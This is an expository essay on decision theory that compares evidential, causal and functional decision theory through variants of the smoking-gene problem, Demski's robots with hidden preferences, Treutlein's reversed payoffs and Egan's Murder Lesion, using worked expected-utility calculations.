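Suppose the gene works by producing a craving, and every agent applies the same procedure to whatever cravings it has. A model of that procedure can predict an agent's choice correctly only if it is given the same cravings as input. The predictor must therefore model the agent's reasoning and also find out whether the agent has the craving, perhaps by reading its genes.

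In the running example, 320 of the 1,000 people have the craving. Suppose everyone follows the same procedure, which is to smoke only if they have the craving. A predictor that gives each model the right input classes those 320 people as smokers. A careless predictor that gives every model the craving classes all 1,000 as smokers, so the 680 people without the craving each lose 100 units because they would have smoked if they had it. If everyone's plan were never to smoke, the 320 would each give up a pleasure worth 10 units and all 1,000 would avoid the loss. FDT, applied to whole plans, recommends never smoking. But EDT and CDT agents without the craving have already observed that they lack it, so they have no reason to care what they would do if they had it.

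In a precise version of the problem, the model's input must also contain no clue that the agent is being simulated. An agent that could tell whether it was in the predictor's simulation would do best to abstain there and smoke in reality, and the predictor would wrongly class it as an abstainer.

A predictor that reacts to what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise resembles an opponent in a game. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a well-known example called Bomb. The agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the predictor has put a bomb in it if it forecast that the agent would take the right-hand box. The agent learns from a note that this is what happened. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, the agent should take the left-hand box even though it contains the bomb, because an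 agent with this policy almost never receives such a note.

According to the critique, this advice is absurd. Defenders compare the agent to a company that never pays ransoms. Extortionists who foresee the refusal leave the company alone, but occasionally one misjudges it and the company suffers the loss. The comparison makes the policy understandable, though a critic can still ask why an agent should stick to it after a misjudgement has happened.

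The same dispute arises in the smoking-gene problem if the agent can take a genetic test before choosing. Suppose the predictor implants the gene only if it forecasts that the agent would smoke after a positive test. An FDT agent plans to abstain after a positive test, so it almost never tests positive. If it does test positive through an error, it gives up the pleasure of smoking and gains nothing. EDT and CDT agents smoke after a positive test, since they have nothing more to learn about the gene and can't remove it. The predictor foresees this and implants the gene. Without the test, EDT recommends abstaining, so a precise version must specify what the agent knows when it chooses.

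The gene could instead change the procedure itself. This is harder to reconcile with FDT, because all agents that follow FDT flawlessly and have the same information make the same choice. A carrier whose urges sometimes override its conclusions is strictly a larger system with FDT as one of its parts, not an FDT agent, and the predictor models the whole system.

This needn't change the advice. Suppose the urge to smoke overrides a carrier's decision half the time, and the predictor foresees when it will. In those cases the agent smokes and loses 100 units whatever FDT recommends. In the other half, FDT's recommendation determines both the act and the forecast, so smoking scores −90 and abstaining 0. Abstaining is still the better recommendation, although the recommendation now matters only half as often. A gene that biases the reasoning behind the agent's recommendation is a harder case,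 because there is then no separate part of the agent for the theory to advise.

### Agents that defy the forecast

One contributor to *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* wanted a counterexample to EDT that neither involves predicting the agent's act nor makes hidden assumptions about self-knowledge, but did not have one. Combining prediction with self-knowledge is especially troublesome because an agent that knows its own code and the predictor's method may be able to work out the forecast and do the opposite.

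Here 1 means smoking and 0 means abstaining. The defiant agent does the opposite of the forecast f, so its act is a = 1 − f. The forecast is right only if f = a, which requires f = 1/2. But a definite forecast is 0 or 1, so no definite forecast is right.

If the predictor and the agent are both ordinary programs, the predictor may never reach a forecast, because it runs the agent's code, which runs the predictor's code, and so on without end. Alan Turing used a similar construction to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A predictor that reads only a gene doesn't have this problem, because the gene's presence doesn't depend on what the agent computes.

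Forbidding the agent to look at its own source code doesn't solve the problem. A program can contain an unlabelled routine that does the same calculation as the predictor, and no general method can detect every such routine. Limiting the agent's computing time works better. If the agent must choose within a fixed number of steps and the predictor can run for much longer, the predictor can follow the agent's calculation to its end, but the agent can't follow the predictor's. The limit is then part of the problem's definition, though, and results about agents with unlimited computing power no longer apply.

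In the predictor version, smoking is better by 10 units whatever the forecast, so a CDT agent that discovered its forecast would smoke in either case, and the forecast "smoke" would be right. A sensible agent therefore has no reason to be defiant, but a theory that compares plans still has to score every available plan, including "find out the forecast and do the opposite".

Pragmatic FDT faces a related paradox. One can imagine a process that is equivalent to the agent's own decision-making only if the agent fails to discover the equivalence. An agent that assumed it could find every equivalence would contradict itself in this case. The theory therefore accepts that agents will miss some equivalences and follow CDT instead.

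### Forecasts that are probabilities

The equation for the defiant agent had the solution f = 1/2, which suggests letting the predictor forecast a probability. Let x be the forecast probability of smoking, and let r(x) be the probability that the agent smokes when the forecast is x. The forecast is right if r(x) = x, which makes x a fixed point of r. If r is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because r(x) − x is zero or more at x = 0 and zero or less at x = 1, so it equals zero somewhere from x = 0 to x = 1. If the agent switches abruptly from smoking to abstaining at some value of x, r isn't continuous, but it can still have a fixed point if the agent randomises at that value.

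Consider a variant modelled on Death in Damascus, in which cancer strikes exactly when the forecast matches the choice. Smoking is still worth 10 and cancer still costs 100. The predictor announces "smoke" with probability x, using a random device that is independent of the agent's. Then:

EU(smoke) = 10 − 100x

EU(abstain) = −100 × (1 − x)

The scores are equal when 10 − 100x = −100 + 100x, which gives x = 0.55. If x is lower, the agent is certain to smoke, and if it is higher, the agent is certain to abstain, so either forecast is wrong. At 0.55 both acts score −45, so the agent is indifferent and can smoke with probability 0.55, which makes the forecast right.

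The repaired predictor has the right probability, but its announcement matches the agent's choice only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5 per cent of the time. The original story requires a predictor that is reliable about individual choices, and no predictor can be reliable in that way for this agent unless it can foresee the outcome of the agent's random device.

Reflective oracles extend the idea to any collection of programs that reason about each other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that a program can use to check whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some number, even if that other program also uses the oracle. It answers "yes" if the probability is above the number and "no" if it is below, and if the two are equal, it may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

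In the example, suppose the agent queries the oracle on whether the predictor announces "smoke" with probability above 0.55. The agent abstains if the answer is "yes" and smokes if it is "no", and the predictor announces "smoke" with the same probability as the agent smokes. If that probability were above 0.55, the agent would always abstain, and if it were below 0.55, the agent would always smoke. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.55, and the oracle returns "no" 55 per cent of the time. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all such programs at once, but no ordinary computer can compute them all exactly.

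There may also be more than one fixed point. Take the predictor that implants the gene it forecasts from, and suppose it now implants the gene with probability x. At the running example's rates, r(x) = 0.8x + 0.2 × (1 − x), which equals x only at 0.5. Requiring the probability to be exactly right therefore determines how many people get the gene, which the predictor's success rate did not. But if all carriers smoke and nobody else does, r(x) = x, so every forecast is right and the story again does not determine who has the gene.

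### A formal model with a hidden state

A simpler approach is to leave the predictor's workings out of the mathematics. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, represent a decision with three variables: a hidden state s that the agent can't observe, an action a, and a percept e, which is what the agent observes afterwards. The hidden state influences both the action and the percept:

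P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

EDT weights the hidden states by P(s | a) and CDT by P(s). Everitt and colleagues apply both rules to the toxoplasmosis case, in which half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy agents do so with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to an agent's utility and the parasite subtracts 10.

EU_e(pet) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

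EU_e(don't pet) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EU_c(pet) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

EU_c(don't pet) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone, and CDT recommends petting it. The probabilities P(a | s) are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour. The definitions require every action to have a positive probability in every hidden state, which serves the same purpose as trembles. But the agent's policy is deterministic, so these beliefs can't be entirely correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter. The inconsistency in the smoking story returns here for EDT, because agents that follow its advice never pet the kitten.

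The framework treats Newcomb's problem the same way. The hidden state is the content of the opaque box, and if the box is full, the agent takes it alone with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the predictor's error rate. The arrow in the graph therefore runs from the box to the act, just as it does from the parasite to the petting. No variable represents the agent's procedure or the predictor's model of it, so the framework can't distinguish a predictor that reads a gene from one that models the agent's reasoning. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about a Prisoner's Dilemma against one's own source code, where the causal graphs they use omit the logical link between the two players.

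Leaving out the predictor's workings also hides the problem of an agent that defies the prediction. In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The policy they call the paradox-lover takes one box if the opaque box is empty and both if it is full. The predictor is then wrong every time, although the model sets its error rate at 1 per cent. The calculation still gives this policy an expected payoff of $500,500, the same as for a policy that always does what the predictor forecast.

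When a forecast does need to respond to the agent, the modeller has to specify the response explicitly. In another example, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes, and the modeller stipulates that signing changes the forecast to "one box". A CDT agent signs because it then gets $700,000 instead of an expected $501,000. An EDT agent expects $990,000 without the contract, so it declines.

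CDT's advice also depends on what the modeller chooses to put in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can merge all the hidden states into one without changing any probability that the agent could observe. In the toxoplasmosis case, the merged model contains only that petting goes with sickness 80 per cent of the time and not petting goes with it 20 per cent of the time. EDT's scores stay at −7 and −2, but CDT now treats the difference in sickness rates as an effect of petting, so it gives the same scores and recommends leaving the kitten alone. They call it an open question which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. Observed frequencies therefore don't determine what CDT recommends unless the modeller also supplies the causal structure.

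EDT has two versions when decisions come in sequence, because the agent can condition on its next action or on its whole policy. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. If it doesn't go, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. An agent that conditions only on its next action expects about −4.3 from staying away, so it sees the doctor. An agent that conditions on its whole policy also takes its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. It expects about −3.5 from staying away, so it doesn't go and saves the fee.

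The second figure assumes that when an infected agent meets no kitten, its second action has an even chance of matching the policy. The model includes this action even though it does nothing. If the action were certain to match, staying away would score about −5.1 and this agent would see the doctor too. If the agent instead conditions on how it would treat a kitten if it met one, its probability of infection falls to 0.2, staying away scores −2, and it saves the fee. "Conditioning on one's policy" therefore has at least two meanings here. The same ambiguity arises for a predictor that models policies, which could forecast either what the agent does or what it would do.

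### A predictor that sometimes models and sometimes reads genes

The following example does not come from the literature. With probability m, the predictor runs a perfect model of the agent's choice, including any slip. Otherwise it reads the gene and classes carriers as smokers. The agent doesn't know which method the predictor used. The agent loses 100 if it is classed as a smoker and gains 10 if it smokes.

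CDT treats the classification as something the agent's choice can't affect. If c is the agent's prior probability of having been classed as a smoker, smoking scores 10 − 100c and abstaining scores −100c, so CDT recommends smoking at every value of m. It would give the same advice if the predictor ran its model after the agent had chosen, provided the predictor didn't look at the choice.

For EDT and FDT the scores are:

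EU(smoke) = 10 − 100 × (m + (1 − m) × g₁)

EU(abstain) = −100 × (1 − m) × g₀

Here g₁ is the probability that the agent has the gene, supposing it smokes, and g₀ is the probability supposing it abstains. An EDT agent that applies the first table of the running example to itself has g₁ = 0.5 and g₀ = 0.059. If an EDT agent knows it has the desire to smoke, both are 0.5, because the desire screens off the gene from the choice. Both are also 0.5 for an FDT agent that knows it has the desire, if it takes its genes to be independent of its procedure's output.

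| m | Smoke | Abstain, using the first table | Abstain, knowing the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | −5.9 | −50 |
| 0.05 | −42.5 | −5.6 | −47.5 |
| 0.1 | −45 | −5.3 | −45 |
| 0.5 | −65 | −2.9 | −25 |
| 1 | −90 | 0 | 0 |

An EDT agent that relies on the first table abstains at every value of m, and raising m strengthens the case for abstaining. If an EDT agent knows its desire, it smokes when m is below 0.1 and abstains when m is above 0.1, as FDT recommends. The two theories agree for different reasons, since EDT relies on the tickle defence and FDT on the assumption that the gene is independent of the procedure's output.

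FDT's answer changes if that assumption is wrong. Let δ stand for g₁ − g₀, the amount by which supposing that the agent smokes raises the probability of the gene. Smoking is better when:

m + (1 − m) × δ < 0.1

If the gene shapes the agent's reasoning, it isn't obvious that FDT should set δ to zero, because a different output might go with a different gene. With δ = 0.05, FDT would recommend smoking only if m were below about 0.053. With δ above 0.1, it would recommend abstaining even if the predictor never ran a model.

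## Can the problem be restored with agents who do not know their own preferences?

To escape both the tickle defence and the charge of inconsistency, a version of the smoking-gene problem needs agents that all follow evidential decision theory (EDT), want different things, and don't know what they want. Abram Demski constructed one in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. (A steelman is the strongest version of an argument that one can build, usually on an opponent's behalf.)

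Demski suspected that an EDT agent that chose its policy in advance could handle every case that seems to need causal reasoning, and he wanted a case that would test this. Newcomb's problem couldn't, because followers of causal decision theory (CDT) leave with less money. XOR Blackmail couldn't either. An EDT agent that chooses its policy before any demand arrives will decide never to pay, since its policy has no bearing on whether the disaster strikes.

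### Robots with a hidden utility function

Each of Demski's robots has two parts. An epistemic module holds its beliefs about the world, including beliefs about causes if the robot follows CDT. A decision module holds the robot's utility function, takes probabilities from the epistemic module and calculates a score for each act. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function or the source code, and it can't observe the decision module. The robot therefore acts on its preferences but can learn what they are only from its actions. This blocks the tickle defence, because the robot never notices a desire.

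A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because getting something to smoke costs a little. All robots value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether it smokes or not. The robots can't see the list or hide their numbers.

| | Utility if the hunter destroys it | Utility if it survives |
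|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, since no smoke-lover survives and the hunter never destroys any other robot. The decision module still has to evaluate them, because a smoke-lover's epistemic module assigns a substantial probability to the robot being of the other type, and the decision module has to value that possibility using its only utility function.

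The hidden utility function corresponds to the gene. It makes some robots smoke and also puts them on the hunter's list, but smoking itself does no harm.

### Equal numbers of each type

Let L stand for being a smoke-lover. The hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers and nobody else, so a robot's probability of destruction is its probability of L. A smoke-lover that follows EDT calculates:

EU_e(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(L | smoke)

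EU_e(abstain) = −100 × P(L | abstain)

A robot that assigns smoking a utility of 10 prefers to smoke if smoking raises the probability of L by less than 0.1. The other robots assign it a utility of −1, so they would smoke only if smoking lowered the probability of L by more than 0.01.

Demski also has every robot tremble with a small probability ε. If all the robots decide to abstain and tremble equally often, smoking is no evidence of whether a robot is a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover then scores smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so all the smoke-lovers would switch to smoking. But if they all did, a robot's action would nearly prove whether it was a smoke-lover. Smoking would then score about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would all switch back.

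The stable pattern lies in between, where a smoke-lover is indifferent. If smoking is rare, nearly all robots abstain, so P(L | abstain) is about 0.5 and P(L | smoke) must be 0.6. Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the other robots do. Then:

P(L | smoke) = k / (k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5

With 10,000 robots of each type and one tremble in a thousand, 15 smoke-lovers and 10 of the other robots smoke, so only about 5 smoke-lovers smoke by choice. Demski suggests that slight noise in the robots' calculations could produce such an odd rate by tipping a few nearly indifferent robots. The rate also corrects itself, because any extra smoking by smoke-lovers makes smoking worse news.

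CDT uses the unconditional probability of 0.5:

EU_c(smoke) = 10 − 50 = −40

EU_c(abstain) = −50

All the CDT smoke-lovers smoke. The hunter destroys the same robots in either population, so a CDT smoke-lover ends up with −90 and nearly every EDT smoke-lover with −100. The other robots get 0 except when they tremble. CDT's defenders can ask here why EDT agents aren't rich, as EDT's defenders ask about CDT agents in Newcomb's problem. False statistics can't explain the EDT robots' worse results, because their probabilities match the frequencies in their own population.

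The repaired case is weaker than the original in one respect, because EDT ranks the two acts equally in the stable pattern and so permits a smoke-lover to smoke. The complaint has to be that EDT is indifferent between the acts when one is 10 units better. A small change, which is not Demski's, restores the prohibition. If smoke-lovers tremble into smoking twice as often as other robots, P(L | smoke) is 2/3 when everyone means to abstain. Smoking then scores about −56.7, against −50 for abstaining, so no smoke-lover smokes on purpose.

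### Other proportions

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* worked out what happens when the two types are not equally common, and checked the results with a short simulation. Let n be the proportion of smoke-lovers. While smoking is rare, P(L | abstain) is about n, and a smoke-lover is indifferent when:

P(L | smoke) = kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

Solving for k gives:

k = (n + 0.1)(1 − n) / (n × (0.9 − n)) = 1 + 1 / (9n − 10n²)

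As n approaches 0.9, k grows without limit. Above 0.9 there is no solution, because the probability of L would have to be greater than 1. Even knowing for certain that one is a smoke-lover would then not be bad enough news to outweigh the pleasure of smoking, so smoking can't stay rare.

Suppose instead that a substantial proportion p of smoke-lovers smoke. A robot that smokes is now almost certainly a smoke-lover and scores −90. Abstaining gives the same score when:

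P(L | abstain) = (1 − p)n / (1 − pn) = 0.9

p = 10 − 9/n

In a group of 1,000 robots with 950 smoke-lovers, p is about 0.526, so 500 smoke-lovers smoke. The 500 abstainers are the other 450 smoke-lovers and the 50 robots of the other type, so P(L | abstain) is exactly 0.9.

| Smoke-lovers in the population | P(L \| smoke) | How often EDT smoke-lovers smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.25 times as often as others tremble |
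| 50% | 0.6 | 1.5 times as often |
| 80% | 0.9 | 2.25 times as often |
| 95% | about 1 | 53% of the time |
| 99% | about 1 | 91% of the time |

CDT smoke-lovers smoke in every row. When all the robots are smoke-lovers, EDT smoke-lovers do too, since smoking has nothing left to reveal.

The table also shows roughly how much self-knowledge EDT needs. If 95 per cent of the robots that notice some faint clue about their preferences are smoke-lovers, the 95 per cent row applies to those robots, and about half of the smoke-lovers among them smoke. A clue that leaves a robot only 80 per cent sure makes almost no difference to what it does.

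### Choosing a policy in advance

Unlike the agent in XOR Blackmail, the robots gain nothing by being updateless, Demski's term for choosing a policy at the start and sticking to it. They have no observations to set aside, and a robot picks its policy with the same hidden utility function it would use to pick its act. Deciding at birth to smoke is therefore as informative about that function as deciding to smoke later. Demski concluded that CDT seems necessary here.

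Another commenter objected that this depends on what a policy may contain. Demski's argument works if the policy must be a self-contained program, but a policy might instead be allowed to consult the hidden utility function, as in "follow CDT, using whatever my utility function turns out to be". The commenter thought there would then be an equilibrium in which robots of both types adopt this program. The smoke-lovers would smoke and the others would abstain, but the choice of program would not reveal a robot's type.

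The other robots spoil this plan, as a reply in the same thread explained. A robot of the other type doesn't know that it is one. It fears that the program will find a love of smoking and smoke, which it regards as a waste of 1 unit. With equal numbers of each type, and if adopting the program reveals nothing, it calculates:

EU_e(adopt the program) = 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5

EU_e(never smoke) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

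So it prefers a fixed rule against smoking. Once the others choose the fixed rule, adopting the program marks a robot as a smoke-lover, and the smoke-lovers face their original problem again. Smoke-lovers are indifferent when P(L | adopt) is about 0.556, which happens when they adopt the program only 1.25 times as often as the others adopt it by accident.

The commenter accepted the correction and added that things get stranger if a robot can revise its policy, because it then has reason to distrust its future self. But the half-unit that spoils the plan is small and comes entirely from the −1 that Demski assigned to the other robots. If they were indifferent to smoking, they would have no reason to refuse the program as long as everyone adopted it. Demski's conclusion about updatelessness therefore holds for his payoffs but is not very robust.

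### Reversed payoffs

Demski had a general reason for thinking the robots show what CDT is for. He found it plausible that EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent, which could condition on every input to its decision. An agent that can't see some of its inputs may mistake their influence on its act for evidence about the world. CDT would correct this mistake by cutting the links that those inputs would have screened off.

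In the robot case CDT does behave this way. A smoke-lover that knew its type would score smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100, so it would smoke, as the CDT robot does without knowing its type. But Johannes Treutlein, who also devised the coin-flip creation problem, gives a case in *All of Johannes Treutlein's Comments + Replies* in which CDT fails to make the correction. He keeps the hunter and the hidden utility function but changes the payoffs.

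| | Utility if the hunter destroys it | Utility if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | +10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Either type abstains | 0 | 0 |

These robots don't mind destruction. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but later makes it terribly ill, so it wants to smoke only if the hunter will destroy it before the illness begins. The hunter does destroy every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes gets +10. With equal numbers of each type, a CDT smoke-lover calculates:

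EU_c(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

EU_c(abstain) = 0

It abstains and misses the 10 units. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that the other type never has any reason to smoke, so if it smokes it must be a smoke-lover:

EU_e(smoke) ≈ 1 × 10 + 0 × (−90) = 10

EU_e(abstain) = 0

Now EDT makes the choice that a robot with full self-knowledge would make, and CDT does not. Treutlein adds that making the robot more confident of its type doesn't remove the problem, because at any confidence short of certainty, some payoffs will still make CDT choose wrongly. For example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure it is a smoke-lover abstains under CDT if smoking and surviving carries a penalty of more than 990.

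A robot's type affects the value of smoking differently in the two cases. For Demski's smoke-lover, smoking adds 10 whether or not the hunter comes, so CDT can reach the right answer without knowing the robot's type. In Treutlein's case, the right act depends on the type, and CDT ignores the only evidence about the type.

However, EDT's success is less secure than the calculation suggests. Suppose the robots also tremble, occasionally doing the opposite of what they decide, and that all of them have so far decided to abstain. The few that smoke do so by accident and are split evenly between the types, so P(L | smoke) is 0.5. An EDT smoke-lover then values smoking at −40, as CDT does, and abstains. It smokes only if P(L | smoke) is above 0.9, which requires smoke-lovers to be smoking already more than nine times as often as the others. Both patterns are stable, and when all the robots decide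 to abstain, EDT smoke-lovers miss the 10 units, as CDT ones do.

### Two states of knowledge in one sum

Treutlein thinks the trouble in Demski's case comes from an inconsistency in the expected-utility sum. The epistemic module calculates the probability that the robot belongs to the other type without using the robot's preferences, but the decision module then multiplies that probability by a smoke-lover's utility. He doubts that the trouble comes from EDT's inability to condition on all its inputs, since missing information is not usually a fault in a decision theory.

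He proposes using the same state of knowledge in both places:

E(U | a) = P(L | a) × E(U_L | a and L) + P(not L | a) × E(U_N | a and not L)

Here U_L is a smoke-lover's utility function and U_N is the other type's. In Demski's case this gives:

E(U | smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

E(U | abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

Every robot now makes the same calculation, whatever its type, so they all smoke, and smoking is no evidence of a robot's type. EDT and CDT therefore agree, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

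But the agreement leaves some robots worse off. A robot of the other type smokes although it would rather not, because it acts on an average of two utility functions instead of its own. In the reversed case, the same method gives smoking a score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot abstains and the smoke-lovers miss out on the 10 units they could have gained under EDT.

Whether the original sum is a mistake depends on what the +10 measures. If it measures enjoyment, a robot that turns out to belong to the other type won't get any, so counting it in that branch is an error. If it measures how much the robot wants to smoke, the sum is correct. Expected utility calculations normally use an agent's actual preferences to evaluate every possibility, including those in which the agent has different preferences. For example, someone who hates cruelty can be appalled by the thought that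 they might secretly enjoy it, because they judge that possibility by their actual values. The robots' story fits either reading, so Treutlein's objection weakens the counterexample without refuting it.

### The magic sword

The commenter Diffractor defended CDT's answer to the reversed case by retelling it as a different story. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and nobody is sure which kind they are. An enchanted sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which good people value at 10 and evil people at 0. It afflicts an evil person with extreme itchiness for life, which everyone agrees is 100 units worse.

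A good person who follows CDT and thinks the kingdom is evenly divided between good and evil people scores taking the sword at −40 and leaving it at 0. Leaving it seems sensible, since they think they are as likely to be evil as good. Under CDT, a good person would take the sword only if they thought more than nine in ten people were good.

Diffractor suspected that readers favour taking the sword because they imagine information that the story doesn't include. A human who pictured doing heroic deeds with it might feel a warm glow, and could reason that an evil person wouldn't feel that. This is the tickle defence again, applied to CDT. Diffractor thought that without that feeling, the intuitive case for leaving the sword alone is very strong.

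The retelling also corrects a detail of Treutlein's payoffs, in a way that makes EDT look worse. In his version, a robot of the other type expects −100 from smoking whatever it believes about itself, so it never smokes on purpose. An evil person in the kingdom expects −100 from taking the sword only if they are evil. Suppose that, apart from rare accidents, only good people ever take the sword. An evil follower of EDT then treats taking it as near-proof of being good, and scores it just below 0, against exactly 0 for leaving it. Only that small difference stops them from taking the sword, which would in fact give them −100, so it is hard to call the reasoning reliable.

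Even so, the sword story supports using CDT as a guide for people who know very little about themselves. It doesn't show that CDT would recover what a self-aware agent would do, as Demski hoped, because a good person who knew they were good would take the sword.

### The gain rule

Demski called the reversed case an excellent example and looked for a rule that would handle both. He wanted to keep CDT's refusal to treat an act as a way of changing one's own preferences, and also EDT's use of the act as information about them. His rule compares each act with its alternative while holding fixed what the act would reveal:

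Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a and do(not a))

To work out the second term, the robot updates on the news that it performs a, then calculates what would happen if an intervention made it do the opposite. It chooses the act with the larger gain.

The rule works for the original robots. If a smoke-lover smokes, that is bad news, but the news would be just as bad if an intervention then made the robot abstain, so the gain from smoking is 10. By the same reasoning, the gain from abstaining is −10, so the smoke-lover smokes. Demski thought the rule would also give the right answer in the reversed case, with a gain of 10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining.

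Treutlein showed that the second figure was wrong. For a smoke-lover in the reversed case:

Gain(smoke) = 100 × P(L | smoke) − 90

Gain(abstain) = 90 − 100 × P(L | abstain)

The gain from smoking is at most 10. Abstaining beats that whenever P(L | abstain) is below 0.8. With equal numbers of each type, P(L | abstain) would be at most 0.5, so the gain from abstaining is at least 40 and the smoke-lover abstains. The rule fails because a robot that abstains becomes more inclined to think it belongs to the other type, for which smoking is disastrous, and so counts avoiding that disaster as a gain.

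Demski conceded that the rule achieved less than he had thought. He had already called it too ad hoc to be right, and it applies only to choices between two acts. Treutlein compared it to Ralph Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory of 2013 and suspected that the rule, like that theory, could lead to circular preferences. Demski thought it resembled Jeffrey's ratifiability test, in which one also updates on an act before evaluating the alternatives. He didn't propose a better rule in that exchange, and Treutlein was unsure whether any descendant of CDT could handle every set of payoffs.

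### Could a sensible agent be this ignorant?

Demski admitted that his robots are badly designed and said he would have preferred an example without this flaw. But he thought the design was a plausible extrapolation from the AI systems of 2017, and a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* supports his view of people, calling it "outlandish" to claim that all agents are always certain of their credences, their utilities and the acts available to them. Someone in a sudden crisis may be unable to tell what they want, and research on implicit bias suggests that people are often wrong about their own beliefs.

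These observations establish that self-knowledge is often incomplete, but the robot example requires more than that. A robot has no inner evidence about its preferences, yet it applies them without error. People who are unsure what they want usually have some clue, and their uncertainty tends to disrupt their choices. So the robot example is evidence about what EDT implies for a possible agent, but only weak evidence about how often a person who follows EDT would go wrong.

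A commenter tried to find a more ordinary kind of ignorance. An agent must decide whether to attempt a mission that brings 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, and it thinks the chances are even. For a cost of 10 it can run a calculation that will move its probability of success to either 1 per cent or 99 per cent. CDT compares three options:

- Calculate, then attempt the mission only if the chances are good: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000) − 10 = 34.5.
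- Attempt it without calculating: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450.
- Do nothing: 0.

A CDT agent therefore runs the calculation. The commenter argued that an EDT agent would be tempted to skip it. If agents like this one always calculate first, those that attempt the mission have nearly always found that their chances are 99 per cent. An EDT agent could then take its own attempt as evidence of good chances, and assign attempting the mission without calculating an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.

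That argument leaves out the agent's knowledge that it has not yet run the calculation. EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including this. Agents that attempt the mission before running the calculation do badly, and the agent can learn this from the rare occasions when one of them tries it. The commenter withdrew the argument and kept the example only to illustrate how badly designed an agent must be for EDT and CDT to recommend different actions.

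Demski posted a sequel, *Smoking Lesion Steelman II*, on 2 October 2017, and published his argument from mixed strategies at the end of that month. The argument assumes that an agent knows how probable each of its acts is, but the robots can't know this without also knowing their preferences. In the population with equal numbers of each type, a robot that knew its probability of smoking was 1.5 times the tremble rate would know that it was a smoke-lover. It would then learn nothing new from smoking, and under EDT it would smoke.

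## What do these cases prove about evidential and causal reasoning?

The smoking-gene problem is usually taken to show that following EDT means mistaking a sign of harm for a cause of harm. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases with a similar hidden cause in which CDT seems to go wrong instead. If both theories fail in cases of this kind, the smoking-gene problem is a weaker reason for preferring CDT than it first appears.

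### The Murder Lesion

Soares and Levinstein discuss James Joyce's version of Egan's Murder Lesion. You are aiming a gun at a despot called Alfred, and you care only about whether your fellow citizens end up better off. If you hit him, life in your country will improve, but if you miss, he will make it much worse. You are a random member of a population in which 20 per cent of people have a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve and makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80 per cent shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0.

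P(shoot) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

P(lesion | shoot) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.667

EU_c(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

EU_e(shoot) ≈ 0.667 × (−30) + 0.333 × 10 ≈ −16.7

CDT therefore recommends shooting, and EDT recommends not shooting. Egan thought it plainly irrational to shoot. Wedgwood found Egan's examples compelling enough to build a new theory around them in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, while staying as close to CDT as possible.

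In the smoking-gene problem, smoking dominates abstaining, so nothing the agent learns about its genes can change CDT's advice. Here, shooting is better by 10 without the lesion but worse by 30 with it, so CDT recommends shooting only while the probability of the lesion is below 0.25. If the agent becomes sure it will shoot, that probability rises to 0.667 and CDT recommends not shooting. But once the agent is sure it won't shoot, the probability falls to about 0.053 and CDT recommends shooting again.

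Some causal decision theorists answer that the agent should keep deliberating until its beliefs stop changing. With these figures, that happens when it thinks it is about 32 per cent likely to shoot. The probability of the lesion is then 0.25, and both acts score 0. This stops CDT from recommending an act that the agent would reject as soon as it decided to do it. But CDT still ranks the two acts equally, while Egan thinks one of them is clearly wrong.

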